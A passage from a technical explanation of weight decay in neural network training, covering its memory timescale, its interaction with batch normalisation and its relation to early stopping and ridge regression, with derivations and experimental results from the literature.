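| 0.003 | 100,000 | 3,300 | under one in a trillion |

In the first run, decay hardly matters. In the last, the weights keep almost nothing from the first half of training.

Published values of $\lambda$ also follow two conventions. The software library PyTorch multiplies $\lambda$ by the step size, as in the formulas above, but Loshchilov and Hutter multiply the weights by $1-\lambda$, without the step size. At a step size of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 in PyTorch is 0.0001 in their notation.

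Wang and Aitchison propose keeping the memory constant in epochs. An epoch has $N/B$ steps for $N$ examples in mini-batches of $B$, so a memory of $\tau_{\text{epoch}}$ epochs requires

$$\lambda = \frac{B}{\eta N\,\tau_{\text{epoch}}}.$$

They trained a residual network and a vision transformer for 100 epochs on datasets of 80,000 to 1.28 million small images. The best $\lambda$ fell steeply as the dataset grew, while the best memory in epochs stayed roughly the same. The same pattern held for a language model with 124 million parameters trained on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text corpus.

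The best $\lambda$ also depends on network size. A common rule sets Adam's step size in proportion to $1/\text{width}$, which lengthens the memory in wider networks if $\lambda$ is unchanged. In Wang and Aitchison's experiments, the best $\lambda$ rose with width, and scaling $\lambda$ in proportion to width kept the best memory roughly constant. The language-model results come from a single run per setting.

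The rule is less certain when a longer run makes more passes over the same data. Loshchilov and Hutter found that runs with more epochs needed less decay, whereas keeping the memory constant in epochs would leave $\lambda$ unchanged. They suggested making the decay inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, based on what they called a few experiments.

For plain gradient descent, each step adds $\eta$ to the effective time, so a memory of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps corresponds to an effective time of $1/\lambda$. In linear regression, this is also about the stopping time at which early stopping matches weight decay.

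### How an L2 penalty becomes an L1 penalty

In a two-layer network, a penalty on squared weights has a consequence that the formula does not suggest. Consider a network with a single output,

$$f(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h\,[u_h \cdot x]_+,$$

where $u_h$ holds the weights into hidden unit $h$, $v_h$ is the weight out of it, and $[z]_+ = \max(z,0)$ is the rectified linear function, or ReLU. Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2014 that an L2 penalty on both layers gives the same trained functions as an L1 penalty on the output weights alone (the sum of their absolute values), with every $u_h$ restricted to length at most 1.

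The proof uses the fact that a ReLU passes positive factors straight through. Replacing $u_h$ with $c\,u_h$ and $v_h$ with $v_h/c$, for any $c>0$, leaves the function unchanged but alters the penalty. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_h\big(\lVert u_h\rVert^2 + v_h^2\big) \;\ge\; \lambda\sum_h \lVert u_h\rVert\,|v_h|,$$

with equality when $\lVert u_h\rVert = |v_h|$. Choosing $c = \sqrt{|v_h|/\lVert u_h\rVert}$ for each active unit achieves equality, so any minimiser of the penalised loss must already be balanced in this way, and its penalty equals the right-hand side. That side does not change under rescaling. One can therefore rescale again until every active unit has $\lVert u_h\rVert = 1$, and the penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_h |v_h|$. Allowing shorter vectors changes nothing, since a unit with $\lVert u_h\rVert < 1$ could compute the same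 thing with a smaller $v_h$. This completes the proof.

An L1 penalty on the output weights does not grow just because a network has more units. If a hidden unit with output weight 1 is split into 100 identical copies, each with output weight 0.01, the function is the same and $\sum|v_h|$ is still 1. With fixed unit-length hidden weights and an L2 penalty on the output weights, the same split would reduce the sum of squares from 1 to 0.01, so spreading a function over many units would nearly eliminate the penalty.

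Capacity then depends on the total $V = \sum_h |v_h|$ rather than the width, so even an infinitely wide network can have bounded capacity. Each unit has slope at most 1, so the whole function has slope at most $V$. The network is also $V$ times a weighted average of single units, taken with either sign. Averaging does not increase Rademacher complexity (the ability to fit random labels), so the network's complexity is at most $V$ times that of one unit.

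Neyshabur and colleagues add that the infinite network always has an optimal solution with at most $n+1$ active units, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Once $H > n$, adding units cannot lower the penalised loss further. However, the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent finds an optimal solution. In their experiments on small subsets of two image datasets, tuned weight decay improved test error only slightly, and larger networks still did better than smaller ones.

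### Layers followed by normalisation

The theorem relies on a trade-off between layers, where scaling one up means scaling the next one down. Normalisation removes this trade-off. Batch normalisation, the most common form in image networks, shifts and rescales each unit's weighted sum to have mean zero and variance one over the mini-batch. Multiplying the incoming weights by any $\alpha > 0$ then has no effect on the output, so $L(\alpha w) = L(w)$. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that training can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the function any simpler.

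The scale does affect the gradient. Differentiating both sides of $L(\alpha w) = L(w)$ gives $\nabla L(\alpha w) = \nabla L(w)/\alpha$, so doubling the weights halves the gradient. The same step also turns a vector of twice the length by only half as much. Together these make the effective step size, the one that governs changes in direction, equal to

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

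Smaller weights therefore mean larger effective steps. Without decay the weights can only grow, because the gradient is perpendicular to $w$ and each step adds to the length by Pythagoras' theorem. With decay, growth and shrinkage eventually balance. If $G$ is the typical length of the mini-batch gradient for weights of length 1, then

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{\lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

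Setting the two lengths equal, and ignoring the tiny term in $(\eta\lambda)^2$, gives

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = G\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

Each step turns the weights by $\eta_{\text{eff}}\,G = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, that is 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. Van Laarhoven's paper gives the effective step size $\eta_{\text{eff}}$ as proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but this must be an error, because it contradicts the paper's own formula for the length of the weights.

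Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call the product $\eta\lambda$ the intrinsic learning rate. In their experiments, a normalised network trained long enough at a constant step size reached an equilibrium that depended only on this product, and not on earlier phases of training. They conjecture that the number of steps needed to reach it is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, the same scale as AdamW's memory. On this view, a small step size can do as well as a large one if training runs long enough.

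The angle does not depend on $G$, so layers turn at the same rate whether their gradients are large or small. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, find that layers also turn at equal rates under AdamW, whereas under Adam with an L2 penalty the rate depends on the size of a layer's gradients. They suggest that this difference is one reason decoupled decay works better.

Van Laarhoven checked the formulas on CIFAR-10 with a small normalised network. Settings with the same effective step size gave roughly the same test error. When the training code reset the weights to length 1 after each update, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference unless $\lambda$ was large.

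Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, ran a more direct test. Decay raised the CIFAR-100 test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, even though every layer but the last had batch normalisation. Most of the gain came from the normalised layers, where the penalty should do nothing. They then trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled each normalised layer to the length it had in the run with decay. Rescaling does not change what the network computes, only its later effective step sizes. It closed almost the entire accuracy gap, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. (The other two mechanisms in the title concern K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of curvature.)

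### When decay matters during training

For linear regression, the timing of weight decay does not matter if training runs to convergence, because the final objective alone determines the solution. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tested whether this holds for deep image networks by switching decay on and off during runs of about 200 epochs.

A residual network trained with weight decay throughout reached a test error of about 5 per cent on CIFAR-10. Switching decay off after 100 epochs did not change the error, although the network then converged on the unpenalised loss. Switching it on only after epoch 50 gave an error of about 7 per cent, no better than never using it. In a further experiment, applying decay for just 50 epochs raised test accuracy by 1.92 points when it began at the start of training, 1.39 points at epoch 25 and 0.24 points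 at epoch 50.

Weight decay that began late in training still made the network's weights smaller, so the network was not simply stuck, but its test error did not improve. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early training has a critical period, in which decay steers the network towards a region with many good solutions.

Bjorck and colleagues repeated the experiment and offer a simpler explanation. The weights grow mostly at the start of training, so early decay keeps them small, and the effective steps large, for the rest of the run. Decay that starts late needs many epochs to undo this growth. When they trained networks without decay but copied the weight lengths from runs with early, late or continuous decay, each network's test accuracy roughly matched that of the run it copied. But Golatkar and colleagues saw a similar timing effect in networks without batch normalisation, where this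 explanation is harder to apply. Removing decay from those networks just after the critical period even improved the result.

The step-size schedule also affects the comparison. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to $\eta\lambda$, and Golatkar and colleagues lowered $\eta$ by 3 per cent per epoch. Late decay was therefore weaker, with 78 per cent of the shrinkage that decay could apply in the whole run falling in the first 50 epochs and only 17 per cent in epochs 50 to 100. Their other schedule, which divided the step size by ten every 60 epochs, also weakened late decay. A constant step size would separate the effect of timing from that of strength, but their runs with one had almost twice the test error and were inconclusive.

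### Regulariser or optimisation aid

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, conclude from results like these that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Their main evidence comes from residual networks trained with the same $\lambda$ but different initial step sizes. After a final phase at the same small step size, the networks had the same training loss and the same weight length, and therefore the same penalised objective. Their test errors still differed, and the networks trained with large initial steps had the lowest.

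Their explanation concerns the noise in stochastic gradient descent. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the weights grow, and the gradients and their noise fade with it. Decay stops the growth, so the noise persists for as long as the step size is large. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise steers the average of the weights towards a minimum of

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2\,\lVert J(w)\rVert^2,$$

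where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $J$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The argument does not need normalisation. In support, they found the lowest test error at an intermediate value of $\eta\lambda$.

In these image experiments, decay did reduce overfitting, so it is a regulariser in the ordinary sense. D'Angelo and colleagues dispute only how it does so. Language models trained on each piece of text about once have almost no generalisation gap to close. In these models, D'Angelo and colleagues found that decay instead lowered the training loss and kept training stable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory.

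Weight length may still affect generalisation even when networks with equal weight lengths have different test errors. Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, split the generalisation gap into contributions from different directions in weight space. Each contribution is the product of how sharply the loss curves and a spread that grows with the size of the weights. In their networks, changing the decay altered the size of the weights considerably, while changing the step size or batch size hardly did. The networks that D'Angelo and colleagues compared could have the same size factor but differ in sharpness.

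Weight decay also helps networks without batch normalisation. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a residual network without batch normalisation from 85.5 to 86.6 per cent. With batch normalisation, the gain was much larger, from 86.1 to 90.7. For VGG16, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.7 points without batch normalisation and 1.9 with it. The effective step size can therefore explain much of the benefit in some networks, but not all of it in every network.

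Recent work on language models leans towards the optimisation view. *Straight to Zero* treats $\lambda$ as controlling how many past updates the weights average over, and *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) links decay to research on how sharply the loss can curve before gradient descent becomes unstable. Language models that make many passes over limited text provide evidence for the older view, since they can overfit badly and benefit from very large decay.

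## How far early stopping and weight decay are equivalent

In linear regression, gradient descent stopped at effective time $t$ and weight decay with $\lambda = 1/t$ produce similar weights. Both shrink the weights more along flat directions of the loss than along steep ones. The amounts of shrinkage differ, however, so which method has the lower test error when both are tuned optimally depends on the problem.

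### How much of the solution each method recovers

Close to a minimum $w^*$, a smooth loss is roughly quadratic,

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In linear regression, with the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2$, the formula is exact and $H = X^\top X/n$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue for each one is the curvature $s$ in that direction. The directions do not affect each other during training, so one can work out the effect of each method one direction at a time. Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, compared the two methods in this way.

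Let $w_s$ be the component of the weights along a direction with curvature $s$. Gradient flow started from zero gives

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} = -s\,(w_s - w_s^*), \qquad w_s(t) = \big(1-e^{-st}\big)\,w_s^*.$$

After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent recovers the fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^k$. For small steps, this is nearly the same as the fraction $1-e^{-st}$ recovered by continuous-time gradient flow at $t = \eta k$. Momentum lengthens the effective time and changes the match.

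Ridge regression settles where the pull of the loss and the pull of the penalty cancel:

$$s\,(w_s - w_s^*) + \lambda w_s = 0, \qquad w_s = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,w_s^*.$$

Both fractions are close to 1 in steep directions and close to 0 in flat ones. In a very flat direction they are approximately $st$ and $s/\lambda$, which agree when $\lambda = 1/t$. In steeper directions, they agree exactly only if

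$$t = \frac{1}{s}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{s}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \lambda = \frac{s}{e^{st}-1}.$$

The table compares stopping at $t = 10$ with ridge regression at $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Curvature | Fraction recovered by stopping at $t=10$ | Fraction recovered by ridge with $\lambda=0.1$ | Stopping time that would match $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda$ that would match $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
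| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.4 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 6.9 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 9.5 | 0.095 |

No single stopping time reproduces ridge regression, because the stopping time that matches it depends on the curvature. With $\lambda = 1/t$, early stopping recovers a larger fraction of the least-squares solution than ridge does in every direction. The gap is largest, at about 0.20, where the curvature is about 2.5 times $\lambda$.

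Changing $\lambda$ does not remove the mismatch. Bishop calls the sum of the fractions the effective number of parameters, and the same sum appears in Stein's formula for the gap between training and test error. In the example, the three weights count as 1.73 effective parameters under early stopping and 1.50 under ridge. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.058 raises the ridge total to 1.73, but ridge then recovers fractions of 0.95, 0.63 and 0.15. It still shrinks the steep direction more than early stopping does, and now shrinks the flat direction less.

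The rule $\lambda = 1/t$ also fails when $\lambda$ or $t$ changes a lot. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) uses the matching time above to estimate how the best stopping time depends on the data's signal-to-noise ratio. The best $\lambda$ is inversely proportional to this ratio, but the best stopping time grows only about logarithmically with it. For a direction of curvature 1, the matching time is 2.4 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 4.6 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 6.9 for $\lambda = 0.001$.

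### The penalty implied by a stopping time

Early stopping in linear regression is exactly equivalent to a quadratic penalty, but one with a different strength in each direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that the weights at time $t$ are the unique minimum of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\,w^\top Q_t\, w,$$

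where $Q_t$ has the same eigenvectors as $H$ and the eigenvalue $s/(e^{st}-1)$ in a direction of curvature $s$. These eigenvalues are the numbers in the last column of the table. The penalty is close to $1/t$ in the flattest directions and almost zero in the steepest. A similar formula holds for gradient descent with a finite step size, provided that the step size is below one over the largest curvature.

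$Q_t$ depends on the training inputs through the curvature. Ridge regression applies the same penalty whatever the inputs are, but stopping at a fixed time penalises a direction less when the inputs vary more along it.

The derivation assumes that all weights share one step size. If an optimiser instead divides the gradient of each weight $i$ by a constant $c_i$, rescaling the weights recovers ordinary gradient flow, and stopping at time $t$ resembles adding the penalty $\frac{1}{2t}\sum_i c_i w_i^2$. Decoupled weight decay with $\lambda = 1/t$ is equivalent to the same penalty. For an optimiser like Adam, early stopping should therefore be closer to AdamW's decay than to an L2 penalty in the loss, at least as long as the divisors change slowly.

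### Why the starting weights must be small

If training starts from $w_s(0)$ instead of zero, the solution becomes

$$w_s(t) = \big(1-e^{-st}\big)\,w_s^* + e^{-st}\,w_s(0).$$

Early stopping thus shrinks the weights towards their starting values, while ridge regression shrinks them towards zero, so the two agree only if the starting weights are small. In a direction with no curvature, gradient descent never changes the starting value, but weight decay gradually shrinks it towards zero.

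Advani and Saxe calculated what large starting weights cost in a linear model whose labels come from a random linear "teacher" plus noise. If there are half as many examples as weights, half of the directions have no curvature. When the noise is weak, these directions contribute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2\big)$$

to the test error, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the teacher's weights and $\sigma_0^2$ that of the starting weights. Starting weights as large as the teacher's therefore double this part of the error, and no stopping time helps. With more examples than weights and weak noise, the starting weights hardly matter, because training can run long enough to erase them.

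Shrinking weights towards their starting values is a drawback when those values are random, but it could help when they come from earlier training on a related task.

### The debate in the 1990s

Bishop concluded from the quadratic analysis that the methods are closely related, but he still recommended regularisation for most applications. He called early stopping "largely ad-hoc" because its result depends on the path through weight space, which varies with the random starting weights and the settings of the training algorithm. The minimum of a penalised quadratic loss doesn't depend on these choices. A penalty also has a continuous coefficient, which Bayesian methods can adjust during training without validation data. It can also express prior knowledge, for example that a handwritten character keeps its meaning when it moves or rotates slightly.

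Bishop's last argument was that one weight decay coefficient is rarely enough. If someone records an input in centimetres instead of metres, the best weight for it becomes 100 times smaller, and a single L2 penalty barely restrains it. He proposed a separate coefficient for each layer's weights, which he thought early stopping could not easily imitate. Early stopping has the same problem with units, because the change makes the curvature in that weight's direction 10,000 times larger, and training then fits the weight almost at once.

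Three years earlier, Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann (1992), in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, had argued in favour of early stopping. They wrote that many ways of choosing a network's complexity corresponded to established statistical methods, but that stopped training was "a true innovation" because it did not require training to converge. However, according to Ali and colleagues, applied mathematicians had used early-stopped gradient descent on inverse problems since at least 1974.

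Advocates of early stopping and of weight decay also disagreed less than it seems. Finnoff and colleagues reported that early stopping worked significantly better when they also pruned weights and added a complexity penalty whose strength changed during training. Bishop's objection that the result of early stopping depends on the path training takes also applies to weight decay in deep networks. Golatkar and colleagues' experiments showed that the same decay has different effects early and late in training.

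### Estimating λ from a stopped network

If early stopping and weight decay lead to similar weights, a stopped network should contain information about the best $\lambda$. Rögnvaldsson (1996), in *A Simple Method for Estimating the Weight Decay Parameter*, used this to avoid training a separate network for every candidate value. At a minimum of the penalised loss, $-\nabla L(w) = \lambda w$. He replaced the unknown minimum with the weights $w_{\text{es}}$ at the early stopping point and tried two estimates:

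$$\hat\lambda_1 = \frac{\lVert\nabla L(w_{\text{es}})\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{es}}\rVert}, \qquad \hat\lambda_2 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla L(w_{\text{es}})\cdot w_{\text{es}}}{\lVert w_{\text{es}}\rVert^2}\right).$$

(His own penalty lacks the factor of one half, so his values of $\lambda$ are half as large as those in the notation used here.)

He tested both on 20 set-ups with small networks. The tasks were a synthetic function of two inputs, yearly sunspot numbers, the daily flow of two Icelandic rivers, and the position of peak pressure in a combustion engine. For each set-up, he averaged the estimates over 100 stopped networks and compared the averages with the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest test error. He also ran a conventional search, with ten networks for each of many candidate values of $\lambda$.

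The ratio of lengths, $\hat\lambda_1$, was about right on average. With two outliers removed, its correlation with the best $\lambda$ was 0.56, compared with 0.74 for the full search. The projection, $\hat\lambda_2$, was typically about eight times too small and had a correlation of only 0.10. In the sunspot example, computing the estimates took 45 minutes, whereas a search over a sensible range would have taken about 20 hours.

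The estimate $\hat\lambda_1$ is a reasonable starting point for a search, but there is little evidence that it can replace one. Its squared error was 0.75, compared with 0.48 for the search, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Rögnvaldsson considered the estimate essentially as good as a search, though he also noted that a single fixed value worked surprisingly well on all four tasks.

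The quadratic analysis may explain why $\hat\lambda_2$ is so low. In the quadratic case, $\hat\lambda_2$ is an average of the penalties $s/(e^{st}-1)$, weighted by the squared size of the weights. The largest weights tend to lie in steep directions, where the implied penalty is almost zero. With true weights of 1 in each of the three directions in the table, stopping at $t = 10$ gives $\hat\lambda_2 = 0.017$. In the same example, $\hat\lambda_1$ is 0.032. It is higher because it is a root mean square with the same weighting, so larger penalties count for more.

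Thirty years later, Rudoler and colleagues developed the same idea into a general method called gradient matching. Given a trained network and a family of penalties, it finds the penalty whose gradient best cancels the gradient of the training loss. With a single L2 coefficient, this reduces to $\hat\lambda_2$. With more parameters, it can recover the whole matrix that Ali and colleagues derived.

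They checked this on linear regressions with 1,000 examples and ten weights, stopped after 500 steps. The penalty matrix is a symmetric ten-by-ten matrix with 55 free entries, but one stopped model gives only ten equations, one for each weight. They recovered the matrix by combining stopped models from ten independent datasets. When they used one model and allowed only a diagonal matrix, the estimate did not match the penalty that early stopping implies. Training to convergence with that diagonal penalty still gave exactly the same weights as early stopping, so a penalty can reproduce one stopped model without being the one that early stopping implies.

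### Comparing the errors in linear regression

Similar weights do not guarantee similar errors, so the errors need a comparison of their own. Suppose that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $a$ be the component of the true weights along a direction of curvature $s$. The expected squared error in that component, called its risk, is

$$a^2e^{-2st} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-st})^2}{s}$$

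for early stopping, and

$$a^2\frac{\lambda^2}{(s+\lambda)^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}$$

for ridge regression. In each formula, the first term is squared bias, from recovering too little of the signal, and the second is variance, from fitting noise.

Ali and colleagues set $\lambda = 1/t$ and compared the formulas term by term, using two inequalities that hold for every $x \ge 0$:

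$$e^{-x} \le \frac{1}{1+x}, \qquad 1-e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

With $x = st$, the first inequality shows that early stopping never has more bias than ridge. The second shows that its variance is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. The total risk is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge for every stopping time, set of inputs and true weight vector.

This bound covers errors in the weights and in predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. Someone using either method would choose $t$ or $\lambda$ to minimise the error instead of fixing $\lambda = 1/t$, and the comparison then depends on how the signal is distributed over the directions.

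### A signal spread evenly over all directions

The best fraction to recover in a direction follows from the trade-off between bias and variance. Recovering a fraction $g$ gives a risk of $a^2(1-g)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\frac{g^2}{s}$, which is smallest at

$$g = \frac{s}{s + \sigma^2/(na^2)}.$$

This is the ridge formula with $\lambda = \sigma^2/(na^2)$. If the true weights are random with the same variance in every direction (an isotropic signal), the best $\lambda$ is the same in every direction, so ridge regression with that $\lambda$ shrinks each direction by exactly the right amount. If the noise and the true weights are also normally distributed, no method has a lower average error than ridge with this $\lambda$.

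Early stopping has to be worse than the best ridge regression on an isotropic signal, but not by much. Ali and colleagues proved that its risk at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times that of the best ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.004. They also compared stopped and ridge solutions whose weight vectors had equal length, instead of pairing them by $\lambda = 1/t$. The two risks then differed by at most 0.5 per cent over the whole path. When the paper was written, nobody had explained why they were so close.

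Advani and Saxe found a similarly small difference in their teacher model, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. The test error at the best stopping time was within 3 per cent of the best possible, and the gap was widest when there were as many examples as weights. The curvatures are most spread out there, so the directions reach their ideal fractions at very different times. Their test error includes label noise, which no method can remove. If that noise were left out of the error, the largest gap would be up to about 5 per cent.

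Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, studied the two methods together by analysing gradient descent on the penalised loss, again with an isotropic signal. They proved that if $\lambda$ is at or above its best value and the steps are small enough, the expected error on new inputs falls with every iteration instead of following the usual U-shaped curve, so stopping early can only increase the error.

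The reason is visible in a single direction. With a penalty, gradient flow recovers the fraction

$$\big(1-e^{-(s+\lambda)t}\big)\,\frac{s}{s+\lambda},$$

which rises steadily towards the ridge solution. At the best $\lambda$, the ridge solution is also the ideal fraction, so every direction approaches its ideal value from below and none overshoots. Without a penalty, each direction passes its ideal value at a different time and then starts to fit noise. No stopping time catches them all, and Stark and Steinberger proved that unpenalised gradient descent never quite reaches the error of the best ridge regression, except in degenerate cases such as equal curvature in all directions.

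They also proposed a way to choose $\lambda$ without a validation set. The best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n},$$

where $p$ is the number of weights and $\tau^2$ is the expected squared length of the true weight vector. Both $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ can be estimated from the training data, at about the cost of one ridge regression. Their plotted example is hard to interpret, however. It has $\sigma^2 = 4$, $\tau^2 = 2$, $p = 1000$ and $n = 500$, for which the formula gives $\lambda^* = 4$, but the caption gives 1.

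### A signal concentrated in steep directions

Stark and Steinberger warn that their result fails if the true weights lie along the steepest direction. The formula for the ideal fraction explains why. It gives a best penalty of $\sigma^2/(na^2)$ for each direction, so directions with a strong signal need a weaker penalty. If the steep directions carry most of the signal, the ideal penalty falls as curvature rises. The penalty implied by early stopping also falls as curvature rises, whereas ridge applies the same penalty in every direction.

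The table applies the risk formulas to three directions with curvatures 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and uses $\sigma^2/n = 0.01$. Each entry is the total risk at the method's best setting.

| Mean squared signal in the three directions | Best ridge regression | Best early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.601 (at $\lambda = 0.01$) | 0.610 (at $t = 69$) |
| 1, 0.01, 0.0001 | 0.048 (at $\lambda = 0.14$) | 0.025 (at $t = 3.1$) |

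Ridge is 1.5 per cent better than early stopping on the even signal, but has almost twice the risk on the concentrated one. There, ridge needs a large $\lambda$ to suppress noise in the flatter directions, which also removes 12 per cent of the signal in the steepest direction. Early stopping removes only 4.5 per cent, because its bias falls exponentially with $st$.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved a much more general version of this result. For any ridge regression with $\lambda \ge 0$, gradient descent can be stopped at a time when its excess risk (the error on new data beyond the unavoidable noise) is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. This holds for any distribution of the signal over the directions, so it settles the case that Ali and colleagues had left open, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes that the true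 relation is linear, that some linear transformation of the inputs has independent components without heavy tails, and that the signal is not too strong relative to the noise.

The reverse is false. Wu and colleagues considered problems in which the $i$-th largest curvature falls off like $i^{-a}$, with a second number $r$ that is larger when the signal is more concentrated in the steep directions. Well-stopped gradient descent has an excess risk of order

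$$n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)},$$

which is the best worst-case rate that any method can achieve. Ridge regression matches it for $r \le 1$. For larger $r$, there are problems on which ridge does no better than $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$, however well one tunes $\lambda$. With $a = 2$ and $r = 3$, the exponents are about −0.92 for gradient descent and −0.80 for ridge. If the constants were equal, ridge would have five or six times the excess risk at a million examples, and the ratio would keep growing with more data.

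Wu and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Stark and Steinberger's, even though Stark and Steinberger conclude that only explicit regularisation is optimal. Stark and Steinberger assume an isotropic signal, for which ridge is the ideal method, and they compare exact risks, so early stopping is suboptimal if its risk is even 1 per cent higher. Wu and colleagues allow any signal and ignore constant factors, so they treat a 22 per cent difference in risk as a tie. Both theorems are consistent with ridge having a small advantage on isotropic problems.

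Which assumption is more realistic depends on the data. An isotropic signal means that the label depends as strongly on directions in which the inputs barely vary as on those in which they vary a lot. In many datasets, the directions with more variation are probably more informative, which favours early stopping. But this is a guess about data in general, and one can compare the two methods on a particular problem with a validation set.

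The advantage over ridge applies to gradient descent on the full training set. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once may be worse than ridge, because the run can end before it has fitted the flatter directions that matter. Single-pass stochastic gradient descent can also be much better than full gradient descent. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with one important direction and at least $n^2$ nearly flat ones. The flat directions together act like a ridge penalty of about $1/n$ that no stopping time can remove. The excess risk of full gradient descent falls no faster than $n^{-0.2}$, compared with about $(\log n)/n$ for a single stochastic pass.

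### Beyond linear regression

Some of the link survives for any smooth convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. Let $z$ be any fixed weight vector. Under gradient flow from zero, convexity gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w-z\rVert^2 = -\nabla L(w)\cdot(w-z) \le L(z)-L(w).$$

Adding this up from time 0 to $t$, and using the fact that the training loss only falls, leads to

$$L(w_t) + \frac{1}{2t}\lVert w_t-z\rVert^2 \le L(z) + \frac{1}{2t}\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

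The right-hand side is the penalised loss of $z$ with $\lambda = 1/t$, so the training loss of the stopped weights is at most the smallest penalised loss at that $\lambda$. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves the same inequality for gradient descent with finite steps. It also shows that the penalised loss of the stopped weights at $\lambda = 1/(2t)$ lies between the minimum for that $\lambda$ and the minimum for a $\lambda$ four times as large.

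Paik and colleagues used the inequality to derive an upper bound on the test error of early stopping in logistic regression, Poisson regression and similar models. The bound shrinks with the number of examples at the same rate as the usual bound for an L2 penalty. Their simulations also showed close agreement between the two methods. Matching rates for upper bounds are weaker evidence of equivalence than the results for linear regression, because the true errors may be well below the bounds and differ from each other.

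The weights can also differ noticeably. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for every smooth convex loss, the ratio of the stopped and penalised solutions' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. They list how the two methods' errors compare in logistic regression as an open problem, because their proofs use explicit formulas for the solution that exist only for linear regression.

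A deep network's loss is not convex, and the rule $\lambda = 1/t$ fails even if all the layers are linear. Suppose a network has two linear layers and one output, so that it computes $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the product of the layers. By the inequality that turned an L2 penalty into an L1 penalty in a ReLU network, the weight decay penalty on both layers is at least $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$, instead of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. A nonzero minimum is still a ridge solution, but with coefficient $\lambda/\lVert w\rVert$. Advani and Saxe showed that a deep linear network with small starting weights still learns flat directions later than steep ones, as a shallow one does, but that a factor shared by all directions sets the speed and makes the start of training very slow.

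For ordinary deep networks, no comparable theorem relates the error of early stopping to that of weight decay. The curvature of the loss changes as the weights move, and the two methods may end up near different minima. If normalisation follows a layer, weight decay mainly changes the effective step size, an effect that the quadratic analysis does not include. The linear theory does apply to networks so wide that they behave like linear models on fixed features, but early stopping then corresponds to a penalty on the weights' distance from their starting values rather than from zero.

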